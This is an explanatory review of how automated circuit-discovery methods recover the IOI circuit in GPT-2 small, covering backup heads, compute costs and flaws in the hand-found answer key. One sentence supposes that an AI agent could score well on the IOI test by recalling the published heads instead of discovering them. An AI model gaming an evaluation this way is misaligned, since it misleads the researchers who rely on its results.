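Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on the simplest possible case of redundancy, a toy model with two heads, a and b. The model outputs 1 if at least one head outputs 1 (an OR gate), so the correct circuit contains both heads. The researchers replaced removed activations with zeros.

| Method | Heads found | Unnecessary nodes found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One | None |
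| Subnetwork probing | One | Several |
| Head importance scoring | Neither | The input |

ACDC and subnetwork probing could drop one head without penalty, and the gradients used in head importance scoring were zero for both heads. The extra nodes are partly due to the set-up, since subnetwork probing and head importance scoring include the input by default. Subnetwork probing also kept the key and value inputs of one head, and Conmy and colleagues were unsure why. They noted that the problem with OR gates has many easy fixes, but considered it more important to explain real language models, where it is less clear which improvements would help. They added that EAP was very effective on real circuits, though it was no better at finding OR gates.

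### Why methods overlook the backup heads

The backup name movers resemble one input to an OR gate, except that they do little while the name movers are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and found that the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the damage predicted by summing their individual effects.

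A method that tests one head at a time in the intact model can't detect a head's backup role. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. Any score that depends only on these three quantities must rank the two heads equally. Real backups are not completely dormant, so they can score slightly higher than irrelevant heads.

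Gong and colleagues' own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. The score is the difference:

growth = effect with the name movers removed − effect in the intact model

In the OR gate, ablating head b has no effect while head a is present but lowers the output by 1 once head a has been ablated, so head b's growth is 1. An irrelevant head has no effect in either case, so its growth is 0. For GPT-2 small, the effect is the average squared change in the model's logits, weighted so that changes to likely tokens count more.

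The next test measured how well several scores separate the eight backup name movers from the other 133 heads, excluding the three name movers. AtP* is Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching.

| State of the model when the heads are scored | Method | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Intact | Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Intact | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
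| Intact | AtP* | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient score | 0.767 |
| Both, taking the difference | Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The low scores at the top of the table are partly due to how the test works. Of the 133 other heads, 15 are in the reference circuit, including the S-inhibition heads, and a good method should rank these 15 highly. A method that ranked them first, the eight backups next and everything else last would recover the circuit perfectly but have an AUC here of only 118/133, or 0.887.

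This explains only a small part of EAP-IG's result. Even assuming that all 15 of those heads outranked every backup, a backup outranks a head from outside the circuit in at most 65% of comparisons. EAP-IG also has the lowest score of the four intact-model methods, although it can in principle detect both inputs of an OR gate. A likely reason is that blending the clean and corrupted prompts weakens the signal to the name movers and the backups together, so the name movers never fail alone and the backups don't take over.

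The difference between the two states matters more than how one measures each effect. Gong and colleagues computed AtP* scores in both states and took the difference, which raised the AUC of AtP* from 0.665 to 0.938. But removing the right heads is essential. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC for the backups was only 0.40.

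A ranking can miss the backup heads and still score well overall. If it placed the 18 other reference heads first and all eight backups last, its average precision would be 0.74. The EAP methods scored higher in Zhang and colleagues' test, at 0.86 to 0.89, so they must have ranked at least some backups well, though the others could still be far down the list.

### Why the negative heads depend on the objective

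The negative name movers are active, but a search that rewards a higher logit difference discards them. Conmy and colleagues consider this a limitation of every method that optimises a single metric, and say that ACDC and subnetwork probing tend to miss these heads. Unsigned scores can keep them, though the evidence that this works on IOI covers only EAP and CD-T.

Pruning by the task metric or ranking by signed score can undo this advantage. Zhang and Wang evaluated their correction to attribution patching on the MIB benchmark, which has one measure for circuits chosen by signed score and another for circuits chosen by absolute score. A method gets credit for including heads that work against the right answer only under the second measure.

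Rewarding the right answer doesn't always make recovery worse overall. Zheng and colleagues trained their masks on a mixture of KL divergence and a penalty for giving the correct name a low probability. They recovered the most of the IOI circuit with a weight of 0.75 on KL divergence and 0.25 on the penalty, and performance dropped sharply with KL divergence alone. Only two of the 26 heads are negative heads, so an objective that discourages including them can still recover more heads overall if it helps to find several others.

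### Why the early heads are harder to find

A name mover writes directly to the output, but a previous token head affects the answer only through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Its effect can be large but hard to measure from the output. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimates the effect of the previous token head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4. Small errors can compound along this route. For example, an estimate that captured 69% of the effect at each of four steps would capture only 23% overall, about the same shortfall as for head 4.11.

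Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, examine how visible these heads are from different points in the circuit. Their method, UNPACK, divides the credit for a head's behaviour among the earlier components that contributed to its query, key or value. It holds the attention weights fixed and does not use patching or gradients. They ran it on 100 IOI prompts, starting from several classes of head, and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. The percentages in the table give the share of runs in which at least one head of the class appeared.

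| Class | Starting from the name movers' queries | Starting from the heads that the class feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Median rank 4, in 63% of runs | Median rank 2, in 96% (S-inhibition values) |
| Duplicate token | Median rank 18, in 5% | Median rank 1, in 95% (S-inhibition values) |
| Previous token | Median rank 10, in 56% | Median rank 3, in 98% (induction keys) |

The early heads are therefore easy to find from one step away and much harder from further along the circuit. This favours methods that work backwards in stages, such as ACDC and CD-T, as long as they don't lose an intermediate head. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 for the name movers' queries and appeared in every run. For the name movers' keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared in 48% of runs. A method that combines a head's query, key and value into one node can't make this distinction.

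The duplicate token row covers only head 3.0 because this ranking excluded layer 0, which contains the other two duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 0.10. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that components in layer 0 receive a lot of credit whether or not a name is repeated. They compared how often each component appeared among the contributors on IOI prompts and on ABC prompts, which have no repeated name. Components from the hand-found circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the ABC prompts, while layer 0 hardly changed.

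A high score for head 0.1 or 0.10 on ordinary IOI prompts is weak evidence that a method has detected that head's role in the task. EAP partly avoids this problem because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, which cancels anything a layer-0 head outputs on both prompts. Methods that use only clean prompts, such as IBCircuit and CircuitKIT's version of CD-T, lack this comparison.

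### Is leaving out a backup head a mistake?

Leaving out the backup heads is defensible if a circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small normally completes these sentences. Wang and colleagues' own 13-head circuit omits them and still nearly matches the full model's logit difference, but a search that returned that circuit would miss half of the reference heads.

The eight backup heads may not all belong in one class. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines how the effects of patching different heads interact, and finds the pattern expected of a compensating head in only five of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10). One of the eight attends to the second mention of the repeated name and has a negative effect. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 15th and 128th when heads are patched individually and ordered by effect. The three backups that Hsu and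 colleagues found with CD-T (10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) are all among the five compensating heads, so some of their five misses may reflect problems with the reference labels more than with the method.

Omitting the backup heads is a mistake if someone uses the circuit to predict what happens when part of the model is disabled. A circuit without backups implies that removing the three name movers should destroy the behaviour, but when Gong and colleagues removed them, the logit difference fell by only 11%. It fell sharply when they also held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. Adding the selected heads to a circuit without backups also reduced its incompleteness (a measure of how differently the circuit and the model behave after parts are removed) from 0.47 to 0.24.

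These two uses need separate scores. The method that finds 16 heads but no backup or negative heads has a true-positive rate of 16/26, or 0.62, against the full key. The rate is 16/18, or 0.89, if the key omits all eight backups, and 16/23, or 0.70, if it omits all but the five compensating backups. The choice of key alone therefore changes the score by up to 0.27.

The same doubt applies to heads that a method finds outside the 26. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that the hand-found circuit does not reproduce the model's errors on IOI, and searches for a small number of extra heads that would account for them. If an automatic method selected such a head, it would be counted as a false positive even though the model uses it.

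## How much compute each method needs

On GPT-2 small, the methods that use the least compute of the six need three passes through the model to find a circuit, and the one that uses the most needs about 33,000. A forward pass is one run of the model on a batch of prompts. In circuit discovery, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it doesn't need to compute gradients for the model's weights. Computing those gradients as well would double the arithmetic.

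### Counting the passes

The table counts a forward pass and a backward pass equally. The subnetwork probing figures assume 1,000 training steps, and the CD-T figures assume a search that retraces the circuit found by hand.

| Method | Passes for one circuit | How they add up | Passes for ten cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32,925 | 2 saved runs + 32,923 edge tests | Up to 329,232 |
| Subnetwork probing | About 2,000 | 1,000 steps × (1 forward + 1 backward) | About 20,000 |
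| CD-T | About 432 | 144 + 120 + 96 + 72 heads | About 3,000 |
| EAP-IG (five steps) | 11 | 6 forward + 5 backward | 11 |
| EAP | 3 | 2 forward + 1 backward | 3 |
| Head importance scoring | 3 | 2 forward + 1 backward | 3 |

ACDC's count of model runs is an upper limit, because an implementation can delete the inputs of a disconnected head without running the model. A high threshold disconnects more heads early than a low one, so ACDC should finish faster.

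EAP-IG needs a forward and a backward pass at each of its five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. The last blend is the clean prompt, so only the corrupted prompt needs another forward pass. This makes 11 passes in total, 3.7 times the three that EAP needs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives the theoretical slowdown as a factor of m, the number of steps, but counting passes gives (2m + 1)/3, or about two thirds of m when m is large. EAP-GP also needs a gradient to choose each step of its path, and Seth and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly twice as much compute as EAP-IG.

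Head importance scoring uses the same passes as EAP but computes only 444 scores, one for each head's query, key and value and one for each MLP. EAP computes 32,491 dot products of 768 entries each, or about 25 million multiplications per token. A forward pass through GPT-2 small takes about 124 million, so the extra scores add little compute.

For CD-T, Hsu and colleagues estimate that carrying one head's relevant and irrelevant parts forward takes about as much compute as a forward pass. This is plausible because the calculation processes two parts per layer instead of one, but covers only about half the layers on average, since it starts at the source head. The total depends on the number of rounds. A search that followed the hand-found circuit would test all 144 heads in the first round, then the 120 heads in layers before the name mover 10.0, then the 96 before the S-inhibition heads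 in layer 8, and finally the 72 before the induction head 6.9. Pruning adds one run of the circuit for every head it tries to remove.

### ACDC's cost grows with the square of the nodes

ACDC goes through the nodes once and, at each node, tests each incoming edge once, so the number of tests can't exceed the number of edges. Syed and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the number of forward passes it requires grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

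The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes (the embeddings, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the output), which form 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. Edges only run from earlier nodes to later ones, and a head has three inputs, so each pair has at most three edges, for a maximum of 37,209. The model actually has 32,491, because MLPs and the output have one input each and heads in the same layer don't connect. A model with 24 layers of the same width would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many.

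The number of possible circuits does grow exponentially, since any subset of the edges could be one. ACDC avoids this by searching greedily.

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the scaling correctly, and their largest model, CodeLlama-13B, is a good check on it. The model has 1,600 heads, 11 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 3.88 million edges, about 120 times as many. Each pass also takes about 100 times as much arithmetic, so ACDC would need roughly 12,500 times as much arithmetic in total as on GPT-2 small.

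EAP would still need three passes, but scoring the edges would no longer be a small part of the compute. Scoring 3.88 million edges with vectors of 5,120 entries takes about 20 billion multiplications per token, more than the 13 billion in a forward pass. In total, EAP would need about 150 times as much arithmetic as on GPT-2 small.

### Measured running times

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with 50 prompts on the unsplit graph of 11,611 edges, and it found a nine-head IOI circuit in 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. On the split graph, larger runs that kept over 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The split graph has 2.8 times as many edges, which would increase the time to only 23 minutes at the same speed. The lower thresholds in the larger runs probably explain much of the remaining difference.

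In the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, ACDC often took hours, while CD-T took seconds and EAP took about as long as CD-T. ACDC's running time is surprising for a node-level search on an A100. Patching each of the 144 heads once takes only 144 forward passes, fewer than CD-T needs, and should finish in seconds or at most minutes. This suggests that ACDC was still testing edges between nodes. If so, the comparison is between a search over edges and a search over heads, and is little evidence of whether decomposing a head's output is faster than patching it.

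Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC, EAP and their own Edge Pruning, which trains a mask for every edge, on a single NVIDIA H100. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges.

| IOI prompts | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18,783 s (5.2 hours) | 21 s | 2,756 s (46 minutes) |
| 400 | 40,759 s (11.3 hours) | 43 s | 2,931 s (49 minutes) |
| 100,000 | – | 12,260 s (3.4 hours) | 3,042 s (51 minutes) |

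The running times of ACDC and EAP grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts. At that rate, ACDC would need about 109 days for 100,000 prompts. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so the method repeats fewer prompts when the dataset is larger.

With 200 prompts, ACDC took about 900 times as long as EAP, although it needed about 11,000 times as many passes. Each pass took about 35 milliseconds per prompt for EAP and 3 for ACDC. A likely reason is that the ACDC code ran more prompts in each batch, which uses a GPU more efficiently. This would also help to explain why EAP with 100,000 prompts took longer than a training run. That EAP run took 3.4 hours and didn't improve the circuits, whose KL divergence from the full model was 3.78, compared with 3.47 with 200 prompts.

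The most recent running times, from July 2026, come from the CircuitKIT comparison by Seth and colleagues, which used 256 prompts for discovery. These times include evaluating each circuit in two ways.

| Algorithm | Time |
|---|---|
| CD-T | 25 s |
| IBCircuit | 63 s |
| EAP | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 140 s |
| ACDC | 3,322 s (55 minutes) |

ACDC was again the slowest by far, but it took less than a fifth of the time that Bhaskar and colleagues measured with 200 prompts. The code, hardware and number of edges kept can evidently change ACDC's running time severalfold.

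Integrated gradients add less time here than the pass counts suggest. CD-T finished discovery and evaluation in 25 seconds, so if evaluation takes about the same time for every method, it accounts for at most 25 seconds of each total. Discovery then took 41 to 66 seconds for EAP and 62 to 87 for EAP-IG, so EAP-IG took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, rather than 3.7 times. Either EAP's time is mostly overhead that doesn't depend on the number of gradients, or these runs used fewer than five steps. On Llama-3.2-1B, where Seth and colleagues timed discovery separately, EAP took 82 seconds and EAP-IG took 140, or 1.7 times as long.

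Gradient methods need almost no extra compute to find finer-grained circuits. On the same Llama model, EAP-IG took 140 seconds to score 528 nodes and 147 seconds to score 1.18 million neurons and head channels. CD-T needs a separate calculation for each source, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Treating each head at each position of a 14-token sentence as a node would raise its first round from 144 calculations to 2,016. The same change would give ACDC about 14 times as many edges to test, or roughly 455,000, which Hsu and colleagues considered impractical.

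Subnetwork probing should take roughly as long as IBCircuit, because it also trains masks on nodes by gradient descent, for 1,000 passes through the data by default. A single training run on GPT-2 small should therefore take minutes at most, and most of the compute goes to repeating the run for different values of λ.

### One circuit or a whole ROC curve

For EAP, EAP-IG and head importance scoring, a complete ROC curve needs no more passes than a single circuit, because one ranking covers every cutoff. ACDC needs a new run at each threshold, because each deletion affects later tests, and subnetwork probing needs a new training run for each λ. Conmy and colleagues tried 32 values of λ on the repeated-text task. At 1,000 steps per value, with a forward and a backward pass per step, those runs would take 64,000 passes.

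CD-T falls between these two groups because only its first round can be reused when the cutoff changes. A different cutoff selects different heads, which become the targets of the next round. For the search in the table of pass counts, ten cutoffs need 144 + 10 × 288 = 3,024 calculations. Hsu and colleagues averaged each method's running time over the cutoffs they tried, so their comparison shows the time needed for one circuit and doesn't account for EAP getting the circuits for all its cutoffs from one set of scores.

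ACDC would need 52 hours to run ten thresholds at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured with 200 prompts. Conmy and colleagues found that most of the points on their ROC curves come from the slow runs, which keep many edges, but they don't expect such large circuits to matter much in practice. Checking how much a circuit depends on the order of the heads takes just as much compute, since ten orders also require ten full runs.

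Under the pessimistic rule, this difference in compute can also affect the scores. With a fixed compute budget, ACDC's curve has fewer points than EAP's, so the area under it can be lower even if ACDC's individual circuits are just as good.

Patching every edge exactly in the intact model would take 32,491 forward passes, about as many as one full ACDC run. This ranks the edges, so the same passes cover every cutoff, while ACDC needs a new run for each one. A ten-point curve would therefore take about a tenth as many passes as with ACDC, but the ranking doesn't account for how deleting some edges changes the importance of others.

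### Memory

Both ACDC and EAP need the outputs of all 157 sending nodes on the corrupted prompts. Each output has 768 numbers per token, so at four bytes per number, a 14-token sentence takes about 6.8 megabytes and 200 sentences take about 1.3 gigabytes. The gradient methods must also store the intermediate activations that the backward pass uses. They can save memory by scoring prompts in small batches and adding up the scores.

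Hsu and colleagues put CD-T's memory use at less than three times that of a forward pass. CD-T needs the extra memory to store the relevant and irrelevant parts separately. They also note that memory use grows in proportion to the number of prompts processed together.

Edge Pruning takes more memory than training masks on nodes because it must store every earlier output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to run it on CodeLlama-13B. Subnetwork probing avoids this extra storage but still needs memory for backward passes. CircuitKIT's version of IBCircuit trains on all its prompts in a single batch. Seth and colleagues give IBCircuit's memory use as a reason for comparing the six algorithms only on GPT-2 small.

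### When checking a circuit costs more than finding it

Computing EAP's scores takes three passes, but measuring faithfulness takes at least one more forward pass for every circuit tested. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tests 17 circuit sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, which takes at least 17 forward passes, and continues up to 2,000 edges if none of these circuits is faithful. These passes are also slower than ordinary ones because the model has to combine clean and corrupted outputs separately for each receiver.

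Other checks need more compute. CircuitKIT's stability test repeats circuit discovery on three samples of prompts. Comparing the circuit with ten random circuits at each of 17 sizes would add 170 forward passes, or only about 0.5% of the compute for a full ACDC run. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also considers testing whether a circuit is complete by comparing it with the model under many random ablations, but describes this as computationally intensive.

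## What agreement with the hand-found circuit does and does not show

The recovery scores in the earlier sections measure agreement with a circuit that people traced by hand in 2022. A high score is good evidence for a method only if that circuit is accurate and important errors lower the score.

### The case for the answer key

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit before anyone tested the six methods on it, so they can't have shaped it to favour one of them. Some of their evidence, such as where each head attends and which names it copies, doesn't come from patching. Because their circuit lists individual heads, comparing a method's result with it shows which parts the method missed, which a single performance figure doesn't show.

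Comparing a discovered circuit with the hand-found circuit can also reveal missing parts that a performance test doesn't detect, such as the negative name movers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness, and that overlap with the hand-found circuit could measure completeness if that circuit were reliable.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the classes. The researchers swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much GPT-2 small's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little. They computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own class than to any other. The human classes scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The test covered 18 heads in six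 classes, which matches the reference circuit without its backups. It supports the grouping of these heads, but it can't show whether other heads belong in the circuit.

The hand-found circuit is not fully independent of the automated methods it is used to evaluate. Conmy is a co-author of both the IOI paper and the ACDC paper, and both papers rely on patching with ABC sentences. Conmy and colleagues also compared possible objectives for ACDC by their ROC curves on IOI, so they designed the method partly around its performance on a task later used to test it.

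The hand-found circuit has also been public for four years. When Haklay and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, with a few errors such as calling head 1.4 a duplicate token head. None of the six methods uses a language model's knowledge of the circuit, but an AI agent that searches for circuits could score well on IOI by recalling the published heads instead of finding them.

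### Finding the heads without finding the circuit

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference nodes. On IOI, its faithfulness was 0%. The same test on the task with years gave 51%.

A node-level score can miss this kind of failure because a node counts as found even if the circuit contains only a few of its edges. A circuit that keeps only one unimportant edge into head 9.9 gets the same credit for that head as one that keeps all the edges the head depends on.

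A circuit can contain every reference head, and so get a perfect score for heads, but still fail because one edge is missing. Suppose it lacks the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", so at that word the first MLP sends later heads its output for "Sally". If head 3.0 relies on this output to recognise the name, it no longer detects a repeat, and the S-inhibition heads have no signal to pass to the name movers about which name to avoid.

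This example shows how the failure could happen, but Hanna and colleagues didn't trace the IOI result to particular edges. They identified the missing edge into the first MLP on another task, subject-verb agreement. On that task, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful.

They also compared circuits across nine tasks, running each circuit on the other tasks' prompts. Node overlap was strongly correlated with faithfulness (0.86), but moderate overlap predicted little. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so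 it can't explain this difference.

A method may also recover part of the reference circuit by finding heads and MLPs that matter for many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines six tasks and five models and finds that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Scoring a circuit found on an unrelated task against the 26 heads would be a simple way to measure this overlap.

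### Errors in the answer key

Conmy and colleagues' edge-level key achieves a logit difference of only 3.24, compared with the full model's 4.11. One of the IOI paper's co-authors later tested the circuit more strictly, using causal scrubbing. Ordinary ablation replaces the output of whole heads, but causal scrubbing follows each route through the network separately. Routes in the proposed circuit carried information from the original sentence, while all others carried information from a sentence with the same template but different names.

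With every MLP allowed on the circuit's routes, the average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the full model's. Results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If they were roughly normally distributed, the circuit would have given the wrong name the higher logit about one time in five, compared with 0.7% for the full model. With 100 sentences, though, the standard error of the average is only about 0.2, so chance can't explain the drop from the published 87%.

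A second version preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%. This suggests that some routes through MLPs matter. Most of the MLP edges in the key may still be unimportant, according to AutoCircuit's documentation, but dropping all of them would probably remove some real parts of the mechanism.

The co-author gave two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. Replacing activations with those from another sentence is more destructive than replacing them with an average, and the original test let the name movers receive the induction heads' output directly, a route the circuit diagram doesn't include. The co-author concluded that the 26-head circuit was probably one of the best small sets of routes for explaining the behaviour, but that many other routes also matter.

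### Is head 9.2 really a false positive?

At its lower threshold, ACDC kept several heads that are not in the reference circuit, including 9.2 and 11.11. Each counts as a false positive, but if the reference circuit is missing many paths, some of these heads may be part of the mechanism.

In the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found a head, 1.0, that was not in the eight-head circuit they compared it with. The researchers who found that circuit by hand later added 1.0 because it improved performance. Two of the original eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, were irrelevant on the task's prompts. A method that correctly included 1.0 and left out 0.2 and 0.4 would have been marked wrong on all three heads when scored against the original circuit.

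The evidence for head 9.2 is much weaker. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC keeps edges with very small effects, and about half the edges in a typical circuit depend on the order of the search. KL divergence also measures changes across the whole output distribution, so a head can stay in the circuit without helping the model choose between the names. Patching 9.2 on sentences from all 15 templates and repeating the search in several orders would be a better test than checking whether Wang and colleagues listed it.

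A few such errors would hardly affect a score over heads. If heads 9.2 and 11.11 both belong in the circuit, a method that ranked them first and the 26 reference heads next would still have an AUC of 116/118, or 0.98. The loss of 0.02 matters only when two methods are nearly tied. It would be more serious if the reference circuit omitted dozens of relevant components, and the causal scrubbing result makes such omissions harder to rule out for edges than for heads.

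### A high AUC can hide a mostly wrong circuit

Precision, the share of selected components that are correct, depends on how rare the correct ones are. Over edges,

precision = 1,041 · TPR / (1,041 · TPR + 31,882 · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With about 31 wrong edges for every correct one, a false-positive rate of 5% admits about 1,594 wrong edges. If a method also finds all 1,041 correct ones, its precision is 1,041/2,635, or 40%.

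| False-positive rate | Wrong edges | Precision with every reference edge found | Precision with half of them found | Precision over heads with all 26 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 319 | 77% | 62% | 96% |
| 5% | 1,594 | 40% | 25% | 82% |
| 10% | 3,188 | 25% | 14% | 69% |

A method can have a high AUC even if its highest-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it ranks 1,594 wrong edges first, then all 1,041 correct ones, then everything else. Its AUC would be 0.95, higher than any edge-level AUC in Conmy and colleagues' comparison on IOI, but a circuit made from its top 1,594 edges or fewer would contain no correct edges.

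Researchers want small circuits. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the model's edges, which is at most about 660. A circuit of that size can't have a false-positive rate above 0.021, so it lies in about the leftmost 2% of the ROC plot. Most of the area under the curve depends on how a method ranks edges that no small circuit would include. For edges, precision and recall at a stated circuit size are therefore more informative than the area under the curve. The problem is milder for heads, because there are only 4.5 wrong heads for every correct one.

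### Why AUCs from different papers are not comparable

The table lists the conditions under which five papers measured agreement on IOI. For papers that tested several methods, the entries describe the main ones.

| | Conmy and colleagues | Syed and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Bian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components scored | Edges, and separately nodes | Edges | Edges, and separately heads | Heads | Heads |
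| MLPs | Included in the key | Included in the key | Left out of the comparison | Left intact and not scored | Not available for selection |
| Prompts | 50 from one template | Clean and corrupted pairs | 1,000 from Wang and colleagues' generator | 25 from mixed templates | Clean prompts only |
| Metric | KL divergence or logit difference | Logit difference for EAP, both for ACDC | Logit difference | Logit difference for CD-T, KL divergence for ACDC | KL divergence |
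| Replacement for removed activations | ABC sentence or zeros | Corrupted prompt | Prompt with a third name at the second mention | Average over ABC sentences for CD-T | Random noise |
| Cutoffs | A range of thresholds, or every k for head importance scoring | Any number of edges for EAP | Top 1 to 200 edges | 90th to 99th percentile in each round | 10% to 100% of heads in ten steps |
| Score | ROC AUC, pessimistic | ROC AUC | Precision and recall | ROC AUC | ROC AUC, pessimistic |

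Each column uses a different test, so scores can be compared only within a column. For example, an AUC of 0.9 over heads with the MLPs left intact doesn't show that a method is better than one with an AUC of 0.87 over edges that include MLPs.

These settings also change the circuits themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* varies several at once on IOI in GPT-2 small, including the intervention type and how scores are combined across prompts, and finds many different circuits. No method consistently produces more stable circuits than the others.

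A method can also get a low score because the key is based on a different kind of ablation from the one the method uses. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed this on the two small compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used. One of these models computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and its key included an edge that carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so a search that patches with corrupted activations can drop that edge without changing anything. Zero ablation would destroy the position information, so a key based on zero ablation must include the edge.

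Miller and colleagues replaced the answer key with one that assumed corrupted activations, and adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to select edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, after earlier scores as low as 0.19, so most of the apparent failure came from the test. The IOI comparison has a similar mismatch, because Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by mean-ablating heads at particular words, while ACDC patches edges across the whole sentence. Nobody knows the exact IOI circuit, so there is no way to calculate how much of a method's shortfall this mismatch explains.

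### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, but the result depends heavily on how one runs the test. The hand-found circuit, for example, has received very different scores.

| How the circuit was tested | Share of the model's logit difference |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: other heads mean-ablated, at the circuit's positions | 87% |
| Conmy and colleagues: other edges patched, at all positions, one template | 79% |
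| Miller and colleagues: other edges ablated, at the circuit's positions | Close to 150% |
| Causal scrubbing with all MLPs allowed | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing with only direct connections between heads | 22% |

A score of 150% is worse than 87% because the circuit is further from matching the model. It is also a problem for the hand-found circuit, because ablating edges at specified positions is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of that circuit. They ablated whole heads, which left in some connections that their diagram omits, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers.

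Miller and colleagues changed several other details and found that most mattered. Replacing activations with those from a single ABC sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. This contradicts a guess in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the two replacements would give similar results. Ignoring the positions the circuit specifies also lowered the score.

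Averaging over more ABC sentences raised the figure. The published 87% corresponds to averaging over surprisingly few, about seven per template according to the paper and about four according to an accompanying post. The post suggests that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers.

When a circuit's logit difference is reported as a percentage of the full model's, the result depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4.5 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 3.25/3.5, or 93%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. On real IOI sentences, dividing first also gave substantially higher results.

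The example also shows that an average can hide large errors on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of scores on IOI, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so the outliers mean little. The general spread is still a weakness, because a circuit that captured the mechanism should work about equally well on most sentences.

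Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was specified, so a circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges. They see no clearly correct choice between using an average and using a single corrupted prompt. Reporting results for both would at least show whether a method's advantage depends on that choice.

### Different sentences give different circuits

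Each of Wang and colleagues' templates has an ABBA order, which names the receiver first, and a BABA order, which names the giver first. Miller and colleagues found that the hand-found circuit consistently scored higher on BABA sentences.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), Rai, Geva and Yao tested EAP-IG's circuits on seven pairs of IOI versions in GPT-2 small and found no pair whose circuits transferred in both directions. The versions included the two name orders, a passive sentence, a third person, an extra clause, and labels such as "Person X" in place of names.

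One of the seven pairs was ABBA and BABA, the two halves of the data behind the hand-found circuit. These halves can therefore yield circuits that aren't interchangeable, even though the hand-found circuit covers both as one task. The template sentence Conmy and colleagues give has the ABBA order. If all 50 of their prompts had that order, they scored circuits found on one half of the task against a circuit for both halves.

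A failed transfer may not mean that the model uses a different mechanism. GPT-2 small completes only 61% of the sentences with three people correctly and 68% of those with an extra clause, and three of the seven pairs include at least one of these versions. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness fell by more than the 3 to 10 percentage points they would expect from the choice of test prompts. But they didn't repeat the search on new discovery prompts, which also affect the circuits EAP-IG finds. Some transfers may therefore have failed because those circuits are unstable, even though the model solves both versions in the same way.

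Faithfulness can also fail to reveal that a circuit combines two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on their mixture of IOI and sequence-continuation prompts, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.63 on IOI, the same as the circuit found on IOI alone. But 32% of the mixed circuit's edges were shared only with the sequence-continuation circuit, which doesn't work on IOI. Measuring precision against the hand-found circuit could expose these edges, if that circuit is complete enough to distinguish irrelevant edges from real ones that Wang and colleagues missed.
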